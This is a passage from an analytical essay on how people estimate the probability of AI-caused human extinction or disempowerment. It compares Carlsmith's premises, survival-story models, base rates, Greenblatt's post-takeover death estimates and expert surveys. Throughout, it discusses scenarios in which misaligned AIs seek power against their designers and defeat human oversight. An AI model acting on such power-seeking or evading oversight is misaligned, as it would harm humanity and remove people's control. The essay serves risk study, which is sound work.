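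In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, propose limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, doubts that the companies have a workable alternative to handover. He thinks their leaders know that people don't want a handover, but he considers every alternative he has seen at least as bad, except not building superintelligence.

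## How can the probability be built up from smaller questions?

There are no data on how often AIs disempower or kill the species that built them, so people who want a probability often break the question into smaller ones, estimate a probability for each and multiply the results. As in the formula for extinction through takeover, each estimate has to assume that all the earlier steps have happened. The product is the full probability only if the outcome cannot happen any other way. Both conditions are hard to meet for AI.

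### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known estimate of this kind comes from Joe Carlsmith, who published his *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* in 2021 while working at the foundation Open Philanthropy. He considers AIs that can make and carry out plans, understand what they could gain from power over people, and outperform the best humans at tasks such as science, hacking or persuasion. He gives a probability to each of six premises, assuming the earlier ones are true.

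| What has to be true by 2070 | Probability, if everything above is true | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| People can build such AIs, and can afford to | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build AIs that won't seek power against their designers' intentions than to build ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some of these AIs do seek power, and cause over $1 trillion of damage between them | 65% | 14% |
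| The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| This loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith doubts the incentives mostly because collections of specialised tools might do the work without any AI that plans. He puts the premise about alignment at only 40 per cent because training that strongly penalises visible power-seeking might prevent much of the problem, and because he expects tests to reveal many failures before release. He also considers a trillion dollars of damage, about six Hurricane Katrinas, very different from the loss of the whole world. People might respond to the damage with recalls, laws and bans, much as nuclear accidents led some countries to build fewer reactors.

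He would add a percentage point or two for scenarios that don't fit the premises. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent. Treating the first premise as now certain, and keeping his other figures, gives 7.9 per cent. Treating the incentives as certain too gives 9.9 per cent.

Carlsmith cautions readers against relying heavily on his numbers. When he tried low and high values for every premise, the result ranged from 0.1 to 40 per cent, and his central estimate varied between about 1 and 10 per cent depending on his mood. Rohin Shah, writing in the Alignment Newsletter, estimated the same premises without looking at Carlsmith's numbers and got 3 per cent, which he later raised to about 4. This is weaker confirmation than it seems, because both estimates share any mistake in how the premises divide up the question.

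### The multiple-stage fallacy

Rob Bensinger objected that the draft's 5 per cent chance of catastrophe by 2070 means 95 per cent confidence that there won't be one. The world already looked to him like one heading for catastrophe, and he asked what evidence could raise the estimate if the present evidence did not. He argued that if a claim is true, careful study shouldn't normally leave you 94 per cent confident that it is false, but he also gave an exception. If an urn holds balls of seventeen colours in equal numbers, you should be 94 per cent confident that the next ball won't be magenta, even if it turns out to be.

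Bensinger suspected that the number of steps had made Carlsmith's estimate too low. Yudkowsky had described this problem in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, using a forecast by Nate Silver. In August 2015 Silver listed six stages Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination and gave each a 50 per cent chance, which made the nomination about 2 per cent likely. By the time Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had passed four of them. Silver's figures implied a 25 per cent chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets put it at 74 per cent. Trump later won the nomination.

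Yudkowsky thinks people who multiply the probabilities of successive stages often fail to imagine how much they would have learned by the time they reached the later ones. Suppose a forecaster thinks we are equally likely to live in a dangerous world, where each of six steps towards disaster has a 90 per cent chance of happening, or a safe one, where each has a 10 per cent chance. At the outset every step looks 50 per cent likely, and multiplying the six probabilities gives 1.6 per cent. But if the first step happens, the world is probably a dangerous one. The second step then has an 82 per cent chance, and each later step has about a 90 per cent chance if the ones before it happen. The chance that all six happen is therefore 27 per cent.

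Carlsmith avoids the simple version of this mistake because his figures are conditional, and he warns that people may find it hard to imagine the earlier premises coming true. I would first check his 40 per cent probability that serious damage grows into disempowerment. It applies to a world in which alignment has turned out to be hard, developers have released dangerous systems anyway, and earlier warnings have not stopped them. Governments in that world may be worse than ours at responding to a disaster. Raising this figure to 70 per cent would raise his overall estimate to 9 per cent.

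People may also list steps that aren't all necessary. Carlsmith accepts that someone might release a misaligned AI by accident, or build one out of scientific curiosity despite having little incentive to. But he doubts that such cases make up more than about half of the risk. If they made up half, the total risk would be about 10 per cent.

Finally, many people avoid giving probabilities close to 0 or 100 per cent. If each of six steps really has a 95 per cent chance, all six will happen 74 per cent of the time, but a cautious person who gives each step 80 per cent will estimate only 26 per cent. Yudkowsky points out that a sceptic can make almost anything look unlikely by adding more steps.

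Carlsmith replies that people who estimate the conclusion directly can easily overlook how many things have to happen first. A forecaster in the same discussion said that good forecasters often break questions down, although his own longest chain had four steps. In his experience, people tend to overestimate the chance that something dramatic will happen, and going through the steps corrects this. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post complained that the name "fallacy" lets critics dismiss a calculation without finding a mistake in it.

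As a check, Carlsmith rewrote his argument with only three premises, gave them probabilities of 65, 35 and 20 per cent, and again got about 5 per cent. The agreement is weak evidence for his estimate, because he chose the figures to be consistent with his original ones. A better test would be to ask people who had never seen the six-premise version to estimate the three premises.

### Four ways to survive

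In *AI Survival Stories* (2026), Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne start from the opposite end and ask how humanity could survive. They describe four ways:

- **Technical plateau:** scientific barriers prevent AIs from becoming extremely powerful.
- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans the research that would make them extremely powerful.
- **Alignment:** extremely powerful AIs exist, but their goals keep them from destroying humanity.
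- **Oversight:** people can reliably detect and disable any AI that has the goal of destroying humanity.

The calculation is like tossing up to four weighted coins, where a single head is enough to save everyone. Humanity is destroyed only if all four land tails:

P(destruction) = P(no technical plateau) × P(no ban, given no technical plateau) × P(alignment fails, given no plateau of either kind) × P(oversight fails, given that everything else has failed)

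Cappelen and colleagues work out the result for five imaginary people. The first four rows of their table give the chance that each way of surviving works if the ones above it have failed.

| | Strong optimist | Moderate optimist | Alignment fan | Cultural plateau fan | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | 90% | 50% | 10% | 5% | 10% |
| Cultural plateau | 90% | 50% | 20% | 30% | 10% |
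| Alignment | 90% | 50% | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| Oversight | 90% | 50% | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| **Humanity is destroyed** | **0.01%** | **6.25%** | **21.6%** | **47.9%** | **65.6%** |

If each of the four ways of surviving has a 50 per cent chance of failing, the chance of destruction is 0.5⁴, or about 6 per cent. If each has a 90 per cent chance of failing, as the pessimist thinks, it is 0.9⁴, or about 66 per cent. If each has a 10 per cent chance of failing, as the strong optimist thinks, it is 0.1⁴, or 0.01 per cent. The pessimist's estimate is nine times the strong optimist's for each way of surviving, but more than 6,500 times as high for the chance of destruction.

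Cappelen and colleagues consider the strong optimist's figures unreasonable because every way of surviving faces a serious problem. AI is improving quickly, and much talent and money is going into making it more capable. Every country that could gain by breaking a ban would have to agree to it. AIs and people may come into conflict over resources or over people's attempts to control the AIs. Oversight would have to keep working as AIs gained new abilities, and even a small risk in each period would add up.

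This last problem matters a lot because the estimate covers a few thousand years. If the yearly chance of destruction were one in a thousand, the total chance would be about 5 per cent over 50 years and 63 per cent over 1,000. The pessimist's 66 per cent and Carlsmith's 5 per cent by 2070 could therefore describe nearly the same yearly danger. The definitions also differ. Cappelen and colleagues' definition of destruction includes some outcomes that people survive, so none of the percentages in their table is a probability of extinction.

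The multiple-stage problem can make these results too low as well. If the moderate optimist added a fifth way to survive, also at 50 per cent, the chance of destruction would fall from 6 to 3 per cent. The failures are also likely to be connected. If alignment failed because companies were racing each other, the same companies would probably have neglected oversight. Cappelen and colleagues acknowledge that the problems facing alignment and oversight overlap. If the moderate optimist therefore gave oversight only a 20 per cent chance once alignment had failed, the chance of destruction would rise from 6 to 10 per cent.

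### Upper and lower bounds

The philosopher Leonard Dung makes the opposite criticism, that the survival-story method may overestimate the danger because it leaves out ways to survive. His main example is a world with many superhuman AIs, most of them misaligned, in which none can take over because the others would stop it, much as other people have always stopped any one person from conquering the world. People survive in this world even though nobody has reliable oversight of the AIs.

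Adding an "anything else" category would make the list complete, but Dung argues that it wouldn't solve the problem, because we can't sensibly estimate the chance of a category if we have no idea what is in it. Broadening the definition of oversight to include a stalemate between AIs doesn't help either, unless the person estimating oversight's chance of success has thought about stalemates.

Dung suggests using the two methods together. Carlsmith's method can miss ways for humanity to be destroyed, so Dung treats its result as a lower bound on the probability of destruction. The survival-story method can miss ways for humanity to be saved, so its result is an upper bound. If someone's lower bound is higher than their upper bound, at least one of the estimates must be wrong. For example, nobody could consistently accept both Carlsmith's 5 per cent and the strong optimist's 0.01 per cent as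 estimates of the same event.

Cappelen and colleagues accept that their figure is an upper bound and are willing to add a world of many AIs as a fifth way to survive. But they doubt that their method overestimates the danger by much. They compare it with estimating how likely a friend is to come to a party by considering illness, a better party and a cancelled babysitter. The friend might stay away for some other reason, but that would be surprising. The comparison seems too generous to me, because we know from experience why people miss parties, but nobody has seen a civilisation survive superhuman AI.

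A fifth way to survive would change some people's estimates much more than others'. If it had a 10 per cent chance of working, the pessimist's estimate would only fall from 66 to 59 per cent. The missing stories would make a large difference only if they were likely to work even when all the others had failed.

Dung's method corrects for stories that people have left out, but not for bad guesses about the stories they have included. The true probability could be below his lower bound if Carlsmith was too pessimistic about alignment, or above his upper bound if the moderate optimist was too hopeful about a ban.

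### After a takeover

In his notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt assumes that misaligned AIs have already taken over, which is where most of these calculations stop, and estimates how many people they would kill. He puts the chance of extinction at about 25 per cent and the expected share of people killed at about 50 per cent. The second figure is an average over many possible outcomes, not a prediction that half of humanity would die.

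Most of the danger in his estimate comes from the AIs' industrial expansion. He thinks there is an 85 per cent chance that the AIs have at least a small motive to keep people alive, either because they care slightly or because someone else would reward them for it. He gives a 20 per cent chance that a small motive isn't enough, for instance because the AIs are impatient or racing each other. The chance that a motive exists and is enough is therefore 0.85 × 0.8, or 68 per cent.

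He also sees a 30 per cent chance of a much stronger motive, which would overcome most of these obstacles. This lowers his 20 per cent to about 15 and raises the 68 per cent to 72. In the other 28 per cent of cases, industrial expansion threatens nearly everyone. He reduces the 28 per cent slightly to allow for AIs that don't want to expand quickly. This leaves a 25 per cent chance that a large share of humanity dies this way, including a 15 per cent chance that everyone does.

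Greenblatt then adds two other causes of death. He estimates an 8 per cent chance that an active wish to kill people causes many deaths, and a 4 per cent chance that it causes extinction. If industrial expansion doesn't kill everyone, he expects the takeover and any failed attempts before it to kill about 25 per cent of people on average, and he puts the chance that they cause extinction at 5 per cent.

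If the three causes are independent, the chance that none of them leads to extinction is 0.85 × 0.96 × 0.95, or about 78 per cent. The chance of extinction is then about 22 per cent, a little below the figure Greenblatt gives. In the 75 per cent of cases where he expects humanity to survive, he thinks about 35 per cent of people die, so the expected share of deaths is:

0.25 × 100% + 0.75 × 35% = about 51%

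The causes are probably not independent, because an AI that cared a lot about people would be less likely to kill them for any reason. Since any one cause is enough for extinction, this makes the chance of extinction lower than it would be if the causes were independent. But even if they overlapped completely, the chance would still be 15 per cent. Dependence can have the opposite effect in Carlsmith's calculation, where every step has to happen.

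The estimate depends far more on the 85 per cent. A commenter on the notes put the chance of AIs caring even a little at no more than 10 to 15 per cent. He thought training had about a 1 per cent chance of producing the right sort of concern, because if developers had managed that, there would probably have been no takeover. He gave another 1 per cent to a bargain with humans in other quantum branches, and 5 to 10 per cent to the AI keeping people alive because of aliens it might meet or trade with.

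The table shows what happens if we use the commenter's figure and keep Greenblatt's other inputs.

| | Greenblatt | With the commenter's figure |
|---|---|---|
| AIs have at least a small motive to spare people | 85% | 10–15% |
| The motive exists and is enough | 72% | 9–13% |
| Industrial expansion kills a large share of people | 25% | 79–82% |
| Industrial expansion kills everyone | 15% | 47–81% |
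| Extinction from any cause | About 25% | 52–83% |

The last two ranges are wide because Greenblatt doesn't explain exactly how he gets from 25 per cent to 15. If industrial expansion again kills everyone in three-fifths of the cases where it kills a large share, the total chance of extinction is a little over half. But he also says everyone would die if AIs with effectively all power had no motive to keep people alive. If we apply that to the commenter's figure of 85 to 90 per cent for AIs with no such motive, and again make a small allowance for AIs that don't expand quickly, the total is around 80 per cent. Changing this one input therefore makes extinction a likely result of a takeover instead of an unlikely one.

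Another reader of the notes doubted that many takeovers would end with about half of humanity dead. This reader argued that people who saw the oceans starting to boil would fight back, so the AIs would either lose early or have a reason to kill everyone. The reader's estimates implied that about 89 per cent of people would die in a takeover. The argument is plausible if the destruction is slow and people can still resist. It is weaker if the AIs already have effectively all power, because they could stop people from fighting back without killing them.

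Greenblatt thinks moderate disagreements about these figures should rarely change what anyone does, since a takeover would be terrible in any case. The disagreements matter more to someone who wants to estimate the probability of extinction. Carlsmith's premises give a 5.4 per cent chance of permanent disempowerment by 2070. Multiplying this by Greenblatt's 25 per cent gives about a 1.4 per cent chance of a loss of power that leads to extinction. The commenter's figure gives about 3 to 4.5 per cent. These results are rough because Carlsmith and Greenblatt don't define the loss of power in exactly the same way.

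### Starting from past events

One could start from how often similar things have happened instead of imagining each step. A family planning a new kitchen might ask how long their neighbours' kitchens took, rather than adding up the builder's estimates for each job. The neighbours' kitchens are a reference class, and the share of them that finished late is a base rate. Good forecasters often start from a base rate and adjust it for what is special about the case.

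Freitas-Groff's *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* collects base rates that might apply to superhuman AI. These rates imply that the chance of human extinction by 2070 is between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6. The table gives the main figures for a 50-year period.

| Reference class | What the figure measures | Range | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newly intelligent or invasive species | Share of other species that die out | 0–67% | 6.7% |
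| Inventions that seemed threatening | Estimated chance of human extinction | 0.6–6.3% | 3.9% |
| Known threats, such as asteroids and biological weapons | Estimated chance of human extinction | 0–0.06% | 0.005% |
| Consumer products | Share with a serious defect | Almost 0–59% | 2.3% |
| Governments and companies | Share of resources they control | 5–50% | 20% |

People who worry about AI often compare our position with that of gorillas, whose future now depends on humans. About half of very large animal species died out soon after humans arrived. But humans are one of eight living species of great ape, and Freitas-Groff knows of no extinctions caused by the other seven. The figure falls from 50 to about 6 per cent when averaged over all eight, and to 0.1 per cent when averaged over roughly 450 species of primate.

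The right figure depends on whether the arrival of a superhuman AI would be more like the arrival of humans or of another ape. The argument for danger is that it would be like the arrival of humans, so anyone who accepts it has little reason to divide by eight. Someone who doubts it can point out that chimpanzees are much cleverer than mice but have never controlled what happens to mice. Another problem with the comparison is that humans killed off other animals partly by hunting them and spreading disease, which an AI might have no reason to do. People also have some chance to decide what an AI is like, which those animals did not have with humans.

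Freitas-Groff also had to decide how to convert human history into AI time, since many of these extinctions took thousands of years. One version assumes that an AI would change the world no faster than a biological species. Another compares the number of computations an AI could perform with the number human brains had performed by the time of the extinctions. The 6.7 per cent average gives weight to both.

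**Conquest.** The analysis has no base rate for conquest, which might seem a more natural comparison because the people who lost power were human. Freitas-Groff considered using the disappearance of indigenous peoples but decided against it, because much of the measured disappearance was absorption into another society rather than death. Even a good base rate would be hard to apply to AI. Conquerors have often wanted workers and taxpayers, which gave them a reason to leave people alive that an AI with its own machines might not have.

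**Inventions.** Humanity has survived every invention so far, but that doesn't mean the chance of extinction from the next one is zero. Freitas-Groff uses a standard statistical rule that starts with no strong view about the rate and then counts the inventions people have survived. After n threatening inventions and no extinctions, it gives:

estimated chance of extinction from the next one = 1 / (2n + 2)

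With ten inventions the answer is 1 in 22, or 4.5 per cent, and with 90 it is about 0.5 per cent. The result depends on which inventions a person at the time could reasonably have feared, and on whether we group similar ones.

Surviving ten inventions is also weak evidence of safety. Even if each had a 37 per cent chance of killing everyone, humanity would survive all ten about 1 per cent of the time. Freitas-Groff thinks the estimates from this class are probably too high as a starting point, because they leave out everything else we know, including how long humans have already existed.

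**Known threats.** The base rates for asteroids, exploding stars and biological weapons are the lowest, a reminder that killing every human is difficult. But unlike an asteroid, an AI with a reason to kill people might look for survivors. Freitas-Groff therefore expects these rates to be too low for superhuman AI, although one could also argue that the figure for AI should be lower because we have less direct evidence of the danger.

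**Organisations.** Governments and companies combine many minds to do things no individual could, so they are in some sense already superhuman. Governments spend the equivalent of about 44 per cent of US economic output, and companies hold over half of the world's assets. These figures aren't evidence about extinction, but they are some evidence that very capable agents can end up controlling a great deal. The comparison with AI is limited because people run and own these organisations and often give them resources willingly.

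Across all the reference classes, the average share of humanity's resources that AI would control is between 16 and 26 per cent, depending on the averaging method. The average chance of extinction is between 0.03 and 4 per cent. This fits the view that AI is more likely to take power from people than to kill them all. But a share of resources isn't a probability of takeover, because an AI that controlled a quarter of the economy might still be under human control.

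The gap between 0.03 and 4 per cent comes mostly from the choice of average. The ordinary average of 10 per cent and 0.1 per cent is about 5 per cent, because the larger figure dominates. Their geometric average, the square root of their product, is 1 per cent. When some of the figures are close to zero, the choice of average can change the answer more than a hundredfold.

Critics sometimes call this sort of argument "reference-class tennis", because each side can keep answering with another comparison. Freitas-Groff replies that we can at least see which comparison a very high or very low estimate requires. Most of the reference classes do not support a chance of extinction above 50 per cent, and the highest figures come from humanity's effect on other animals.

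Freitas-Groff treats these base rates as a starting point that more specific arguments should raise or lower. Suppose two people learn a fact about AI training that is three times as likely to be true if AI will cause extinction as if it won't. The one who started at 4 per cent should move to about 11 per cent, while the one who started at 0.03 per cent should move only to about 0.09 per cent. They could agree completely about the new evidence and still have estimates that differ by a factor of more than a hundred.

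## What do surveys, forecasters and researchers estimate?

Most of the probabilities people quote for an AI catastrophe are answers to a survey or forecasting question, or numbers someone gave a journalist, rather than results of calculations like Carlsmith's or Greenblatt's. Their meaning depends on the exact question and on who chose to answer it.

### The AI Impacts surveys

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed machine-learning researchers four times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the answers that 2,778 researchers gave in autumn 2023. All of them had published in one of six leading venues in 2022.

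Each researcher received one of three versions of a question about extinction. The first was how likely "future AI advances" were to wipe out humanity or disempower it in a "similarly permanent and severe" way. The second was how likely "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" was to cause the same outcome. The third was the same as the first, but with a time limit of 100 years.

| Version of the question | 2022 | 2023 |
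|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | Median 5%, mean 15.7% (149 people) | Median 5%, mean 16.2% (1,321 people) |
| Inability to control AI | Median 10%, mean 20.5% (162 people) | Median 10%, mean 19.4% (661 people) |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | Not asked | Median 5%, mean 14.4% (655 people) |

The means are much higher than the medians because a minority of respondents gave very large numbers. For example, if five people answered 1, 2, 5, 10 and 63 per cent, their median would be 5 per cent and their mean 16.2 per cent, the same as in the first row for 2023. A newspaper could accurately report either figure.

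The second version produced higher numbers than the first in both years, even though losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI could ruin humanity and should therefore have been rated less likely. Different people answered each version, so nobody contradicted themselves, but mentioning loss of control may have made the danger easier to imagine.

Nearly everyone also answered a separate question in which they had to assume that machines will at some point do every task better and more cheaply than people. They divided 100 per cent among outcomes from extremely good to extremely bad. They gave "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 9 per cent, down from a mean of 14 per cent in 2022. The 9 per cent mean is well below 16.2 per cent, even though assuming that such machines exist should make disaster more likely, if it changes anything.

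The researchers' other forecasts were just as sensitive to wording. They gave even odds that machines could outperform people at all *tasks* by 2047, but at all *occupations* only by 2116. Grace and colleagues also cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of extinction risk from AI were nearly a million times lower if they had first seen examples of unlikely events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and had to answer in the form "1 in X". In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, Grace replies that a researcher who believed the risk was one in a million would have entered 0 or 1 per cent, not 5. That seems right, but an answer of 5 per cent could still be either a considered judgement or just a way of saying "unlikely but possible".

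Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects to the framing of the extinction question. It also cites critics who say speculation about the far future distracts people from the harm AI already does to privacy, labour rights and victims of discrimination.

### Who chose to answer

For its 2023 survey, AI Impacts emailed about 18,500 researchers at working addresses, and 15 per cent replied. About half of those who replied put the risk at 5 per cent or more. That is only seven or eight of every hundred researchers invited, and the views of those who did not reply can only be inferred.

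To limit bias in who responded, AI Impacts described the topic in its invitation only as "the future of AI progress" and offered most participants $50. Of those who answered anything, 95 per cent reached the last page, so few people can have quit in annoyance at the questions about extinction. Most reassuringly, the median was also 5 per cent among people who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the effects of smarter-than-human machines, so that figure cannot have come only from people who were already very worried about AI. Some groups were less likely to reply, but their absence would skew the results in different directions. Among these groups, women expected fewer extreme outcomes, good or bad, while people who had studied in Asia gave higher medians for extinction or disempowerment.

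Self-selection can distort results far more than this. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how an audience at Harvard answered nearly the same question. Their mean before the event was 50.5 per cent, three times the AI researchers' mean. People who attend an event about AI and extinction are likely to be worried about it already. But the audience also answered more than two years after the researchers and chose from ranges instead of typing a number, so self-selection may not explain the whole difference.

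A survey can also make researchers look unconcerned about extinction. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed more than 4,000 of them. UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* explains that the team asked an open question, "What worries you most about AI?", and concluded that the existential threat was not most researchers' main worry. AI Impacts puts that survey's response rate at 4 per cent. Even if the sample were perfect, the result would be compatible with the extinction estimates, because someone can put the chance of extinction at 5 per cent and still worry more about deepfakes, which are already here. In the AI Impacts survey, 86 per cent of respondents thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern.

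Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported a survey in which over half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. About 35 per cent of respondents to AI Impacts' 2023 survey said slower progress would make them most optimistic. Opinion may well have shifted, but respondents were asked different questions, and neither group was asked for a probability. AI Impacts ran its next survey in 2024, and according to the *FAQ*, the results will be available "soon".

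### A tournament that failed to produce agreement

AI researchers know a lot about AI but lack the forecasting record that superforecasters have, at least on questions that resolve within a few years. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute put 80 superforecasters and 89 experts into a tournament about threats to humanity. Hadshar, who summarised the AI results with the institute, gives median estimates for an AI catastrophe by 2100 of 2.13 per cent among the superforecasters and 12 per cent among the domain experts. A catastrophe means the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. For extinction caused by AI by 2100, the medians were 0.38 and 3 per cent, according to Longterm Wiki's entry *Forecasting Research Institute*.

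The organisers had expected the gap to close, but the participants did not reach a shared answer. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* describes the plan, in which the experts would bring knowledge, the superforecasters would bring judgement, and teams competing for cash prizes would debate until they agreed.

Three years later, Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared the two groups on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and found them about equally accurate overall. Longterm Wiki reports that the experts had given an average probability of 24.6 per cent to the AI advances that then happened, against 9.7 per cent from the superforecasters. Counting only advances that happened favours whoever gives higher probabilities, so this gap isn't good evidence that the experts were better at forecasting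 AI. Both groups underestimated how fast AI would improve, which is a reason to raise any estimate of danger that relied on slow progress, but is little evidence of whether a very capable AI would harm people.

### Why experts disagree

The Forecasting Research Institute then ran a smaller experiment, described in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), with 22 participants chosen because they disagreed. The worried participants, all experts in the subject, put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at 20 per cent. The sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12 per cent. After long discussion, neither side had moved much towards the other.

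The two groups were much closer on a broader question about the next thousand years. The sceptics gave a 30 per cent chance, and the worried group 40 per cent, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being. Much of their disagreement was about how soon the harm could come and how bad it would be, which comparing 20 per cent with 0.12 per cent does not show.

Another explanation is that many experts have never encountered the arguments. Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* and found that only 21 per cent had heard of instrumental convergence. The least concerned tended to be the least familiar with such ideas. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) highlights Field's finding that experts fall into two camps, those who see AI as a tool people can control and those who see it as an agent they can't.

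Unfamiliarity with the arguments about AI risk probably explains some of the low estimates from machine-learning researchers, but the causation may also run the other way, because people who find the danger implausible are less likely to keep reading about it. Unfamiliarity can't explain the low estimates from superforecasters, who spent months of 2022 hearing the arguments from people who believed them and still put the probability of extinction from AI well below 1 per cent.

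### Forecasts from 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) repeatedly surveys over 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. Its ninth round ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the panel's estimates of the chance that AI directly causes a catastrophe in which more than 10 per cent of humanity dies within five years. The panel gave separate estimates for a world where AI remains a capable assistant and for one where, by 2030, it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical work.

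| Catastrophe by | Median expert, slow AI progress | Median expert, rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

If progress is rapid, the median expert puts the chance of a catastrophe on this scale from any cause at 15 per cent by 2100, and attributes about two-thirds of that risk to AI. The forecasters broadly agreed that fast progress is more dangerous because society has less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would come first and frighten governments into acting.

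To turn these figures into one overall probability, we would need to know how likely rapid progress is. The panel's first round did not provide that estimate, although it seemed to, because the question asked people to predict other people's judgements. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected its report after readers noticed, according to the comments on its *Introducing LEAP*.

Superforecasters sometimes give higher risk estimates than experts do. In the ninth round, their median probability for an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050 was 70 per cent, compared with 62 for the experts and 35 for the public. People can evidently expect AI to cause serious accidents without expecting it to kill a large part of humanity.

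In March 2026, the mean estimate among users of the forecasting website Metaculus was a 5 per cent chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100. *The Economics of p(doom)* attributes about 3 percentage points of this to AI. Anyone can join Metaculus, and a correct forecast of extinction would not earn the usual rewards for accuracy, because nobody would be alive to receive them.

*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 language models from 33 developers answered the first AI Impacts question. Almost all the models gave loss of control as the most likely cause. Such models are trained on text that includes the surveys and the debate around them, so their 10 per cent estimate adds very little to what people had already written.

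### Public statements in autumn 2026

Estimates in the news that autumn were higher and covered shorter periods. In September, Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" at more than 10 per cent, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026). Slashdot's *Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill All Humans'* (2026), quoting the BBC, gives the period as the next decade. Hubinger's minimum is twice the median answer from AI researchers in 2023, although he meant literal extinction within ten years, while their answers also covered disempowerment and had no time limit.

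Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, said there was at least a 10 per cent chance that AI could lead to human extinction, which he called "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. In November, Paul Christiano told an audience at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", according to Forbes Australia. He gave no probability, and a takeover would not necessarily kill anyone.

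*Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) collects other estimates of p(doom). The AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy has said 99.99 per cent, Elon Musk around 20 per cent, and Dario Amodei between 10 and 25 per cent for a catastrophic outcome. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said 10 to 20 per cent and called such numbers a gut feeling. Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, thinks doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". Scribner also charts data from researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland, in which experts put the chance of catastrophic harm from dangerous AI capabilities between 2025 and 2030 at 21.5 per cent. The same experts put the chance of such harm from false information at 12.8 per cent, so "catastrophic" must cover much milder events here than in the LEAP question.

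These people are not a representative sample, because journalists look for striking numbers and a researcher who thinks the risk is 0.1 per cent has little reason to post about it. There may also be pressure to understate the risk. In his resignation post, reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), Jacob Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press but express fear elsewhere.

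### The chance of surviving a takeover

Almost none of these sources asks whether people would survive if a powerful misaligned AI existed, or if one had already taken over.

| Whose estimate | Event | Period | What it assumes | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or severe disempowerment | Any time | Nothing | Median 5% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Outcome as bad as extinction | Long run | Machines can do every task better | Median 5% |
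| Tournament experts, 2022 | Extinction | By 2100 | Nothing | Median 3% |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction | By 2100 | Nothing | Median 0.38% |
| LEAP experts, 2026 | Over 10% of people die | By 2100 | Rapid AI progress by 2030 | Median 10% |
| Hubinger, 2026 | Everyone dies | Ten years | Nothing | More than 10% |
| Christiano, 2026 | AI takeover | Three years | Nothing | "High risk" |
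| Greenblatt | Extinction | Within 300 years of a takeover | AIs have taken over | About 25% |

The first AI Impacts question counts extinction and permanent disempowerment together. A researcher who thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that AI takes all power from humanity would therefore answer 5 per cent, whether they were sure that everybody would then die or sure that everybody would live. AI Impacts acknowledges that it can't separate the two outcomes, but sees some evidence in respondents' written comments that literal extinction was only a small part of what they had in mind.

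The LEAP question has the opposite fault. It would not count a takeover that left nearly everyone alive, but it would count a plague that terrorists made with an obedient AI. The question is conditional on how capable AI becomes, not on whether AI is misaligned.

The 2022 tournament comes a little closer, because its participants estimated the chances of both catastrophe and extinction. Dividing the median extinction estimate by the median catastrophe estimate suggests that the experts thought about a quarter of AI catastrophes would end in extinction (3% divided by 12%), and the superforecasters a little under a fifth (0.38% divided by 2.13%). These ratios are rough, because the median person on one question may not be the median person on the other. The experts' median for extinction was about eight times the superforecasters', but the two ratios were much closer. Most of the disagreement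 therefore seems to have been about whether AI would cause a catastrophe, not about how many people would survive one.

Even so, a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity is not the same as a takeover. On the narrower question, we have estimates from only a few individuals. Greenblatt puts the probability at about one in four, some of his readers put it considerably higher, and Yudkowsky and Soares put it close to certainty. All of them had thought about AI takeover enough to write about what comes after it. Someone who considers a takeover very unlikely has little reason to do that, so these estimates almost entirely exclude the sceptics who lower the median in every survey.

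## Can a meaningful probability be given at all?

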